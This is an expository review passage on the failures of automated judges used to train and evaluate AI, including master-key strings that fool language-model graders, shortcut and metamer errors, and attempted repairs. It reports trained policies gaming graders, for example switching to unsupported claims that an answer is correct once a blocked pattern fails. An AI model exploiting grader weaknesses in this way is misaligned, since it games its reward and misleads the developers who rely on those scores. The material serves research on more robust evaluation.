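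Most of these wrong solutions would convince an ordinary reader too. The result also applies to checkers without a reference answer. A grader with the reference can compare final answers and ignore the reasoning, so a persuasive argument should affect it less. Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline in graders with references as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested properly. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

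Harder questions and stronger models can also increase false rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that the checkers in the study by Zhou and colleagues rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models. They explain that only the stronger models could solve the complex questions whose answers the rules handled badly.

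### A judge that found violations people did not see

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, describe a judge that was far stricter than people. They trained a model to pose as a customer and get a flight-booking assistant to break its rules. For four of the 20 rules, a language model helped decide whether the assistant had broken them. One of the four required the assistant to get confirmation before changing a booking.

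Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed on only one, for a kappa of 0.985. The table compares the judge's labels with theirs on the other 207.

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases and the people flagged 20%. They agreed on 39.6% of the cases, and chance alone would give 34%, so kappa was only 0.084. The people rejected all of the judge's flags on the confirmation rule. The assistant rarely made or changed a booking, so there was usually nothing to confirm.

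Before this comparison, the researchers had checked only whether the judge labeled conversations consistently, which would not reveal a mistake it made every time. On 50 conversations, repeated runs gave the same label more than 90% of the time.

The 121 wrong flags were false rejects for the assistant, which had followed the rules. But the model posing as a customer earned a reward for each violation it provoked, so the same flags acted as false accepts in its training. With one training method, flags for failing to get confirmation rose from 133 to 302 between checkpoints, and an exact check of the booking records confirmed none of them.

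The judge's errors had little effect on the main result. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with exact checks, the share of rules their best models could get the assistant to break fell from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of methods did not change. Two people who had worked on the project provided the human labels, which is a weakness, but the booking records support their labels on the confirmation rule.

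### Judges certified by other judges

Human marking is slow, so developers often measure a new judge against an established one. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against people, then used it to label the 8,000 answers on which they tested other graders. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues cited a new grader's 96% agreement with GPT-4o as evidence that the grader was accurate, though they acknowledged that GPT-4o accepted master keys. In a later version, they also compared the grader with people and reported a kappa of 0.90.

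Errors can add up along such a chain. If a new judge agrees with the established judge on 96% of answers, and the established judge agrees with people on 95%, the new judge could agree with people on anything from 91% to 99%. Its agreement with people is near 99% if it differs from the established judge mostly where the established judge is wrong, and near 91% if it repeats the established judge's mistakes and adds its own.

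When answers are meaningless, measuring a grader by its agreement with GPT-4o can favour the worse grader. On the GSM8K questions answered with "Let's solve this problem step by step.", a grader that, like a person, always rejected the sentence would agree with GPT-4o only 46.4% of the time, while one that made all of GPT-4o's mistakes would agree with it every time. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their grader on master keys directly.

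Agreement among several judges is also weak evidence, because they can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. All nine models missed the human majority's label on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same label, it matched the human majority's only 90.9% of the time. Some of the pairs were also hard for people, but Kohli estimates that this difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall.

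Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol classified the outcomes of 90 research questions in astronomy. They gave the same label to 67 of them, for a kappa of 0.60, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional human raters. The older GPT-4.1 agreed with the raters slightly more, at 0.26. The raters agreed with each other even less, at 0.17, so the low figures do not show that the models were wrong. But the models' agreement with each other would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were.

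## Why human and automated judgments diverge

Agreement studies measure how often an automated judge and a person give different verdicts, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes. A judge may have learned the wrong cue, or may discard a detail that people find decisive. It may have no way to report that an item is not an answer at all. A language-model grader may solve the question itself instead of marking the response. Several of these causes can apply to the same judge, but experiments can test them separately because each leads to different predictions.

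### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right verdict in a judge's training data but is not the reason for it. Suppose a training set contains photographs of 1,000 men, 400 of them bearded, and 1,000 boys, two of them wearing false beards. A beard is 200 times as common among the men, so a model trained on the photographs will probably learn to treat it as strong evidence of adulthood. This works on ordinary faces but misleads the model when a 12-year-old draws on a moustache, which a person would recognise as pencil and disregard.

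Experimenters can test for a shortcut by changing only the suspected cue. When Sarridis and colleagues added simulated stubble to under-age faces, the models reversed a fifth of their correct rejections on average. NIST used zoomed images that cut out the hands and frame around a fake, and one liveness algorithm's miss rate rose from 1.6% to 60%. Both results are good evidence of a shortcut.

The evidence on language-model graders is mixed. Phrases such as "Solution" often introduce real solutions, so a grader could have learned to associate them with correct answers. This association should be weaker for less familiar words. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted "Solution" as a correct answer to 40.1% of the school arithmetic questions in GSM8K. It accepted the Chinese equivalent for 25.0%, the Spanish for 1.9% and the Japanese for 0.5%. None of the four words answers an arithmetic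 question, though the Spanish one is closer in meaning to "answer" and the Japanese one to "explanation".

Qwen2.5-72B accepted each of the four words for 77% to 91% of the same questions, and a blank space for 89%. A blank space contains no words that could have appeared with correct answers in training, so a shortcut is a poor explanation for this grader's behavior.

### Different inputs that a network treats as equal

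Recognising a dog requires ignoring details such as its pose and the lighting. A judge that ignores too much has what vision researchers would call excess invariance. The judge's verdict on an item x has the form g(f(x)), where f reduces x to a description and g determines the verdict from that description alone. If f(x) = f(y), the judge must give x and y the same verdict, however different they look to a person. For a test suite, f(x) is the list of outputs on the tested inputs, so any two programs that agree on those inputs get the same verdict.

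In a neural network, f is a series of stages, each computed from the one before. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for inputs that a network treats as equal to a natural image or sound. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations (the numbers a stage produces) at a chosen stage nearly matched those of, say, a photograph of a dog. Later stages depend only on that stage, so the network also classifies the altered noise as a dog. They call such an input a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

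In each experiment, about 20 people sorted images into 16 categories or picked the word in a sound clip from 793 options. They recognized metamers less well when these were generated from later stages of a network. For the latest stages of the standard image networks, recognition was close to chance, and many of the metamers looked like static. Two speech networks gave a similar result. Image networks trained without labels did too, so labelled training can't be the sole cause.

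Feather and colleagues also tested whether a known shortcut, reliance on texture, was responsible. Geirhos and colleagues had found that image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that training on pictures with altered textures reduces this reliance. The metamers of networks trained on such pictures were just as hard for people to recognise, so reliance on texture does not fully explain excess invariance, although other shortcuts could still contribute.

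Training a network on images altered to fool it made its metamers easier for people to recognise, while training on images with random alterations of the same size did not. Even after training on the images altered to fool it, people recognised metamers generated from the network's late stages less well than natural images. A network's resistance to small alterations also did not reliably predict how well people recognised its metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

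A network's metamers were often hard for other networks to recognise too, and the ones other networks could recognise were mostly the ones people could. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than something the task requires it to ignore. This fits two earlier results. Images evolved to fool one network usually got a different label from another, and NIST's testers caught more impersonation attacks when they combined four liveness algorithms.

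The experiment probably understates the difference between people and networks. Participants had to choose one of the 16 categories, so they sometimes got credit for a guess about an image in which they saw nothing.

### Judges that cannot answer "none of these"

Image classifiers also have to choose from a fixed list, while a person can usually say that a picture shows nothing. Some of the divergence could therefore come from this difference in allowed answers rather than from what the classifier detects in the picture.

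Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by giving people the same choices as a classifier. They used 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet and asked online participants, about 200 per experiment, to guess the machine's label. In a fourth version, they did not mention a machine and asked what the picture was.

| Choice offered | Participants who agreed with the machine more than chance | Images with more agreement than chance |
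|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| All 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 79% |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |

These percentages make the agreement look stronger than it was, because they include every participant who picked the machine's label more often than chance, even if only somewhat more often. In the first version, people chose that label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With all 48 labels on offer, it was among the participants' five most popular choices for only 63% of the images.

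Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. A person can express this difference but a classifier cannot, so its label of "bagel" for an orange blob may mean only that "bagel" was the best label available. Zhou and Firestone concede that participants probably did not recognise most of the images spontaneously.

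A 2020 reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argues that human agreement with the machine was weak and varied greatly across people and images. It attributes the remaining agreement to the limited choice of labels and to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. In five further experiments that controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Participants rarely chose the machine's label when other available labels also matched those features.

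Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated this objection. In a second version of their experiment, participants chose between the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", which both suit a curved golden shape. Most participants still tended to agree with the machine, but agreement was above chance for fewer of the images than with random labels, as would be expected if the objection were right. The dispute matters less for wrong acceptances, because both sides used forced choices and neither result suggests that a person free to answer "nothing" would call the blob a bagel.

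People also make more machine-like mistakes when they have little time. Zhou and Firestone describe a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which a distorted picture of a dog, shown for 63 milliseconds, led people to choose "cat". The researchers had passed the images through a model of the human retina while designing them, so images made only to fool a machine may not have the same effect. Still, the result shows that an untrained person's judgment depends on the conditions. A reviewer who has only a fraction of a second to check an item might accept something they would reject if they had more time.

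Adding a missing option evidently reduces these errors only if the network also has features that distinguish the inputs that belong in it. Nguyen and colleagues tried an extra class for fooling images, which helped AlexNet but not the digit network.

Missing options and missing context are good explanations for two of the reported failures. An age estimator returns an age for any face, even a game character's, and the bus-lane software in Bath read a number plate in a picture with no vehicle.

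### Why the largest graders accepted more blank answers

Missing options cannot explain why the master keys work, because graders can always answer NO. Greater ability does not remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, and found that the problem rose and fell with size in a similar way on all five question sets. The table shows this pattern alongside each size's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) and the mechanism Zhao and colleagues suggest.

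| Size (billion parameters) | Acceptance of master keys | Kappa with people | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | lowest | 0.10 | compares the wording literally |
| 1.5 and 3 | much higher | 0.83 and 0.82 | accepts on loose similarity |
| 7 and 14 | low (12.6% for 7) | 0.80 and 0.88 | compares carefully |
| 32 and 72 | high again (66.8% for 72) | 0.88 and 0.88 | solves the question itself |

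The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with people no better than the 1.5-billion model, which gives little support to the claim that it compares more carefully. There is also no clear evidence that agreement declines among the largest models. On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of difficult marking tasks with human labels, the 32-billion model was the most accurate of the seven, at 81.3%, while the 14-billion and 72-billion models scored 78.4% and 78.3%.

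The self-solving hypothesis is that the largest models, when grading, work out their own answer, find that it matches the reference answer, and output YES without comparing either one with the response. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had observed this in the largest models. The revised version reports only that Claude 4 sometimes did this and other models rarely did, and offers it as a hypothesis for the rest.

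If the hypothesis is right, a grader should accept master keys mainly on questions it can solve, and so accept them less often as the questions get harder. The results from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough test of this, though they did not run one themselves. The table shows how often, on average, graders accepted the ten master keys, first when they gave only a verdict and then when they reasoned in writing and the majority of five verdicts decided the result. GSM8K is the easiest set and AIME the hardest.

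| Grader | GSM8K, verdict only | MATH, verdict only | AIME, verdict only | GSM8K, reasoning | MATH, reasoning | AIME, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |

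With written reasoning, all four rates fall as the problems get harder, and in each family the larger model accepts more at every level. The response also makes little difference, as on GSM8K, where Llama-3-70B's rates for the ten keys all lie between 96.1% and 97.0%. One would expect these results from graders that solve the problem and then approve the reference.

The hypothesis fails for the Llama models when they judge without written reasoning. Llama-3-8B accepted master keys on 82% of the olympiad-level problems, and a small model from 2024 could not have solved that many without writing out its reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet, the only model in which the researchers report seeing the behaviour, does not fit the hypothesis either, because it accepted master keys more often on the harder sets.

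A grader that cannot see the question should not be able to solve it. Removing the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and to nearly zero on the other maths sets. But it also cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 0.7%. That model is supposed to compare answers carefully, so the shorter prompt may help for reasons other than preventing self-solving. Self-solving can also hardly explain why Qwen2.5-72B, without seeing the question, still accepted a blank space 51.3% of the time on the open-ended questions of NaturalReasoning.

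Experimenters could test this directly by having each grader solve the questions first, then checking whether it accepts a blank space mainly on those it got right. They could also replace the reference answer with a wrong number. A grader that compares its own solution with the reference should then reject the blank space, because the two no longer match, while a grader with a general bias towards YES should still accept it.

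### When the reference contradicts the grader

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers in this way, but with full-sentence answers in place of blanks. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They gave each of 13 graders one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. A grader that follows the reference should accept the Joyce John II answer and reject the Buffon answer.

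The table shows accuracy on science questions (SciQ) when the new reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Grader | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the reference. But a grader that rejected everything would still score 50%, because half of the answers match. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 35.1%, so it must also have accepted answers that contradicted the reference. Its accuracy is the average of two shares, the matching answers it accepted and the contradicting answers it rejected. Even if the first share were zero, the second would be only 70.2%, so the grader accepted at least 29.8% of the contradicting answers.

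In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used references that matched the grader's own answers, and the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. The graders could therefore follow the instructions as long as the reference did not contradict their own answers. This supports the part of the self-solving hypothesis in which a grader uses its own answer when it should not. It doesn't show that a grader will approve a blank response when its own answer matches the reference. A person who saw a random name in place of Buffon might also suspect a misprint, so not every departure from the reference is unique to machines.

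Lee and colleagues found that the problem was much smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o agreed with people less (kappa 0.79) than people agreed with each other (0.90), and that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge in some of the disputed cases. It predicts that newer models will be no better, because GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy in the paper's tests of conflicting information. But those tests did not involve marking answers, so Lee and colleagues' result for GPT-5 is more relevant.

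### Why written reasoning can mislead a grader

Huang and colleagues have a different explanation for graders that reason in writing. They suggest that a bad answer can steer the reasoning, and that the training also matters. Training a grader only to choose between two verdicts rewards disregarding style, while a grader trained to produce whole explanations has to model many features of text and may learn accidental associations among them.

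Written reasoning lowered some of the acceptance rates in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so it is not harmful in itself. Experimenters could run two tests that Huang and colleagues did not. The first would check whether reasoning steers the verdict, by keeping the response fixed and replacing the grader's reasoning with reasoning it had written about a different response. If it does, the verdict should change. The second would check the effect of training, by training two copies of one model on the same marked answers, one with explanations and one without.

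In a comparison of general-purpose models with versions specialised in maths, Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted an average of 12.0% of bad answers across 13 patterns, while the general model of the same size accepted 1.2%. For one pattern, an unsupported claim that the answer is right, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 61.6% and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 7.6%. A model trained to write solutions may tend to complete a fragment instead of marking it. The grader that accepted "{" in the transcript did something similar when it supplied the missing number from the reference answer.

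### How selection finds a judge's errors

Whatever the source of a judge's errors, choosing outputs by their score makes those errors more common among the chosen outputs. Suppose an output has true quality Q, and the judge gives it the score S = Q + e, where e is the judge's error. Let Q and e be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. For a randomly chosen output, the expected error is zero. But a high score can come from high quality, from a favourable error or from both, so for an output with score s:

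expected error = s × 0.5² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.2s

On average, error makes up a fifth of the score. The best-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of 2.8, of which 2.2 is quality and 0.6 is error. The best of 1,000 averages 3.6, of which 2.9 is quality and 0.7 is error. Selection is still worthwhile here because quality keeps rising, although the score overstates it by a growing amount.

Rare, large errors are much more harmful. Suppose one output in 1,000 is blank, with a quality of −3, and the judge scores every blank 5, higher than almost any real attempt can score.

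| Outputs to choose from | Chance that a blank wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.5 | −0.8 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is worse on average than one picked at random.

Reinforcement learning repeatedly favours high-scoring outputs, which has a similar effect to picking a single winner. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy on general science questions, the reward from their trained grader began to diverge from GPT-4o's marks after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2. After training, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 36.4% before. A policy trained with a rule-based checker reached 41.4%.

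Selection can exploit a grader's errors only if the policy produces outputs that trigger them. Huang and colleagues' trained grader accepted 29.5% of lone symbols and the model it was trained from accepted 23.6%, but their policy exploited only the trained grader. They suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original model. Lyu and colleagues later measured a much wider gap in acceptance rates for "{" alone, which offers a simpler explanation.

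### Which explanation fits which judge

| Judge | Best-fitting explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites and proof checkers | Excess invariance | Follows from the design: only the tested inputs or the formal statement count |
| Finger-vein matcher | Excess invariance | Its formula ignores ambiguous blocks, and an object built to exploit this worked on a scanner |
| Spam filters, essay graders and age estimators | Shortcuts | Adding harmless words, long words or stubble changes the result |
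| Liveness checks | Shortcuts, for some algorithms | Removing the surroundings of the face hides the fake |
| Image and speech classifiers | Excess invariance, with missing options as a further cause for images | People cannot recognise the metamers, and an extra class helped one of two image networks |
| Language-model graders | No single explanation | Results differ by model, prompt and question set |

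The idea that language-model graders solve the problem themselves instead of judging the answer fits the open models best when they reason in writing about maths. GPT-4o's verdicts depended so much on the wording of a meaningless answer that it was more likely taking a shortcut. Neither explanation accounts for Llama-3-8B, which gave only a verdict and accepted master keys (meaningless answers that fool judges) on olympiad problems it could not solve. Using a judge's scores to select outputs or train a model can make any of these faults worse.

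## Trials of ways to repair automated judges

Researchers have usually tested a repair against a single kind of error, often the one that prompted it. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found only seven that tested a defence against exploitable false accepts while a policy was training, and each covered one task or a few models. Other trials used fixed sets of answers, which can show that a repaired judge rejects old exploits but cannot show whether a policy would find new ones.

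### Training a grader on bad examples

Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 marked answers that another team had used to train the grader Multi-sub RM. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical sentence states the task, such as finding the average of some donations, but gives no answer. Zhao and colleagues labelled all 20,000 sentences wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them together with the original 160,000 answers. The table shows how often each grader accepted the ten master keys and how closely it agreed with people.

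| Grader | Average | Worst case | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained to grade | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Same model, 160,000 marked answers (Multi-sub RM) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Same model, with the 20,000 bad examples added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with the 20,000 bad examples added | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in marking answers, although the trained graders also had a different prompt. The bad examples removed most of the remaining weakness and barely reduced agreement.

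The repair also worked against some strings unlike the added sentences. None of the ten keys was in the training data, and four of them are punctuation marks or a blank space. On the open-ended questions of NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM was weakest, the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space and from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon. But all ten keys are short and have no substantive content. Zhao and colleagues did not test the grader on long gibberish, fake instructions or unsupported claims that an answer is right. They also did not search for new strings that fool it, or train a policy against it.

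Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Li, Wu and Liu searched for strings that another judge accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten training runs, the mean number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. The repair prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused across two datasets. However, a new search found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies in these runs evidently did not write such strings often enough to learn them, but another policy might.

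### Graders that give only a verdict

When Huang and colleagues used the verdict-only grader xVerify-3B in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the policy reached 21.7% in the final steps, compared with 15.3% for the best version trained on the same data with rules alone.

Lyu and colleagues ran six experiments with the smaller xVerify-0.5B, and no policy exploited it, even though they had trained the policies to write bad answers. This is because the grader accepted each test string on at most 0.4% of problems. A pattern that made up 4% of responses would therefore earn at most 256 × 0.04 × 0.004, or about 0.04 rewards per step. That is about 12 rewards in 300 steps, while the quickest exploit in the other runs needed 234 rewards.

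Both results are encouraging, but neither team searched for new strings that fool xVerify. On ordinary answers, xVerify-3B was also less accurate than General-Verifier, which explains its verdicts. xVerify-3B accepted 78% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, while General-Verifier accepted 86%. For both, 90% of accepted answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which using xVerify as the reward, instead of a rule-based checker, improved a policy's score by only 0.8 points.

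### Rules first, model second

Huang and colleagues' combined judge has a language model reconsider only the answers that the rules reject. It also did better on fixed answers, accepting about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone. More than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

This repair raised scores on maths benchmarks by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. The gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rules alone recognised only 47% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report a faster version that gained 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step. Its developers did not report how often the second judge accepted wrong answers.

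That omission matters because the combination accepts an answer if either judge does. If the rules wrongly accept a share a of some kind of bad answer, and the model wrongly accepts a share b of those the rules reject, then:

combined false-accept rate = a + (1 − a) × b

For a lone bracket, a is zero, so the combined rate is b. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Huang and colleagues' trained grader accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and placing rules in front of it does not lower that figure. The rules protect correct answers from the model's false rejections, but every meaningless answer still reaches the model. The policy in Huang and colleagues' failed run could therefore exploit the grader even though a rule-based checker evaluated each answer first.

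### Blocking a known pattern

Once a team knows which pattern a policy is exploiting, it can write a rule to reject that pattern. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked. Their detectors flagged none of 12,500 genuine reference solutions, so blocking a pattern should cause few false rejects.

Policies exploited the judge in all four runs. In two runs, the researchers had blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they had blocked the pattern that the policy exploited first. The policies switched to other patterns, and began exploiting the judge only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

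Lyu and colleagues predicted each replacement from its exposure, and three of the four predictions were right. In the fourth run, they expected fake system notices to spread. The judge accepted these notices on 30% of problems, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output, so writing a notice gave the policy almost no advantage. The policy instead learned to claim that it had analysed the problem and that the answer was correct, which the judge accepted about 61% of the time.

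A broader rule might do better than blocking one pattern at a time. All the problems in these runs had whole-number answers, so rejecting any response without a number would have stopped most of the 14 patterns. The style check that Froger and colleagues added to their grader for smartphone agents was similarly broad. But people mostly use language-model graders for questions whose answers have no such fixed form.

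### Changing the training instead of the judge

A team can also keep the faulty judge and limit the damage during training. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker, such as accepting any response with the word "python", and tried replacing it with an exact checker at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that using the exact checker every ten steps was enough when the planted error would only have held accuracy down, though the policy learned more slowly. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker every second step, and a team that can run it that often has little need for the faulty judge. Even then, the policy kept writing the text that triggered the error.

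Other methods correct the reward for the judge's known error rates. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and the correction raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. Nobody has tested these corrections against a false accept that a policy can learn to trigger. The corrections assume that a judge's errors are random, but a master key violates that assumption.

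A third approach uses the policy's internal activity to detect cheating. Researchers identified a pattern in a small model's activity that accompanied cheating on programming tasks, and reduced the reward for responses that showed it strongly. The share of cheating responses fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The trial covered only one kind of exploit.

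### More thinking and more judges

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, asking a grader to reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts raised some false-accept rates and lowered others. One reason is that majority voting favors whichever verdict the grader gives more often. If a grader wrongly accepts an item in 30% of independent attempts, the majority of five is wrong only 16% of the time, but if it does so in 60% of attempts, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

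A panel of different models should help more if the models make different mistakes. Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of the nine models that had judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. Suppose two judges each get 30 of 100 items wrong. They will both be wrong on about nine items if their errors are independent, and on all 30 if their errors coincide completely. With a correlation of 0.39, close to the average Kohli found, they will both be wrong on about 17 items (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17).

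Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by k. If the votes have an average correlation φ, the variance of their average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. The panel is then worth fewer independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Five judges give about 1.95, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the result above 1/φ, or 2.6.

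The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. Choosing one model per developer did not help, since the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Having the judges write out their reasoning raised the average correlation between them to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

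Kohli's items were ordinary sentences, some of them hard for people too, so the figure of two votes may not hold for meaningless answers. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a panel that accepts an answer only when all its members do could work better there, because it cannot accept a string more often than its strictest member. A panel of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet would accept any master key at most 15.2% of the time on any question set, while the worst case for each model alone was above 37%. Combining liveness algorithms helped similarly. Zhao and colleagues did not test such a panel, and it would fail a correct answer if even one member wrongly rejected it.

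### Fixed rules against model judges in security testing

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, September 2026) found fixed rules less safe than language models, the opposite of what the maths experiments suggest. In automated security testing, a tool attacks a website or other service and then decides from the response whether the attack worked. Fujiyama and Shamim asked whether someone who controls the response can make a harmless one pass as proof of a security hole.

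One rule looked for words such as "password" in data that the service returned without a login. Adding the sentence "no password is returned to the client" to a harmless response made the rule report a leak in 88% of cases. A person would read that sentence as a sign that the service was safe. The table shows the share of manipulated harmless responses wrongly confirmed and the share of known findings confirmed for each method of reaching a verdict.

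| Method | Wrongly confirmed | Known findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original fixed rules | 97% | 100% |
| Majority of six language models | 6% | 55% |
| Rules first, then the six models | 99% | 100% |
| Rules based on evidence the attacker cannot write, or on two separate signals | 0% | 18% |

The combination did worst because it accepts whatever either part accepts. Here the weak part was the rule, whereas in maths it was the model. A maths checker compares the response with a reference that the policy does not control, so the policy has to produce the right value. The security rule only looked for words that an attacker could know and write. Rewriting the rule to look for the shape of a password instead of particular words did not solve the problem. Two such versions resisted the added sentence, but they also matched 66% and 79% of unaltered responses.

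Fujiyama and Shamim repair a check by making it rely on evidence the attacker can't write. For example, the tool can change a record and then read it back from the server separately. They could also predict which checks would fail from whether the attacker could write the deciding evidence. They made predictions for 16 further checks before attacking them, and 13 were right. When they allowed the attacker to insert a line break, all 16 were right.

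Most of the known findings came with only one signal, so the stricter rules confirmed few of them. With a third verdict, "refer to a person", the tool missed no known findings and confirmed no manipulated responses. It referred 97% of the manipulated responses and none of the unaltered ones, so an attacker could create a lot of work for the reviewers.

The 100% for the original rules means little because the labels for the known findings came from those rules. The evidence also came mostly from one application, and the models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters in the main comparison. The repair assumes the attacker is a third party. If the tested system is hostile, it can see the secret values the tool sends and return them.

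### A Go program that lost again after each repair

The longest series of repairs concerns KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. KataGo doesn't judge other people's work, but it has to judge which groups of stones are safe. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo but lost to amateurs. The most effective attack led KataGo to form a ring of stones and fail to defend it before the attacker captured it, a mistake beginners can learn to avoid.

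KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined the results. Each row of the table shows a version of KataGo against an attacker retrained to beat it. The last column shows how much KataGo searched before each move; 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo version | Repair | Attacker's wins | Search steps per move |
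|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More than twice as much of this training | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023, different attack | Same | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Positions from both December attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |

In the fourth row's attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. That attack did not use a ring, but the 2024 attacker went back to rings, in a larger and more oblong form.

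Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of repair, alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 search steps. A new attacker, trained without seeing the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of the computing power used for the final version, won 81% of games at 512 steps. More search made the final version harder to beat, so the repairs had some value.

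A third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, but ring attacks beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns mainly from games against an opponent with the same blind spots. A person can apply one explanation to all the variations of the ring, but training KataGo on some rings did not reliably prepare it for others.

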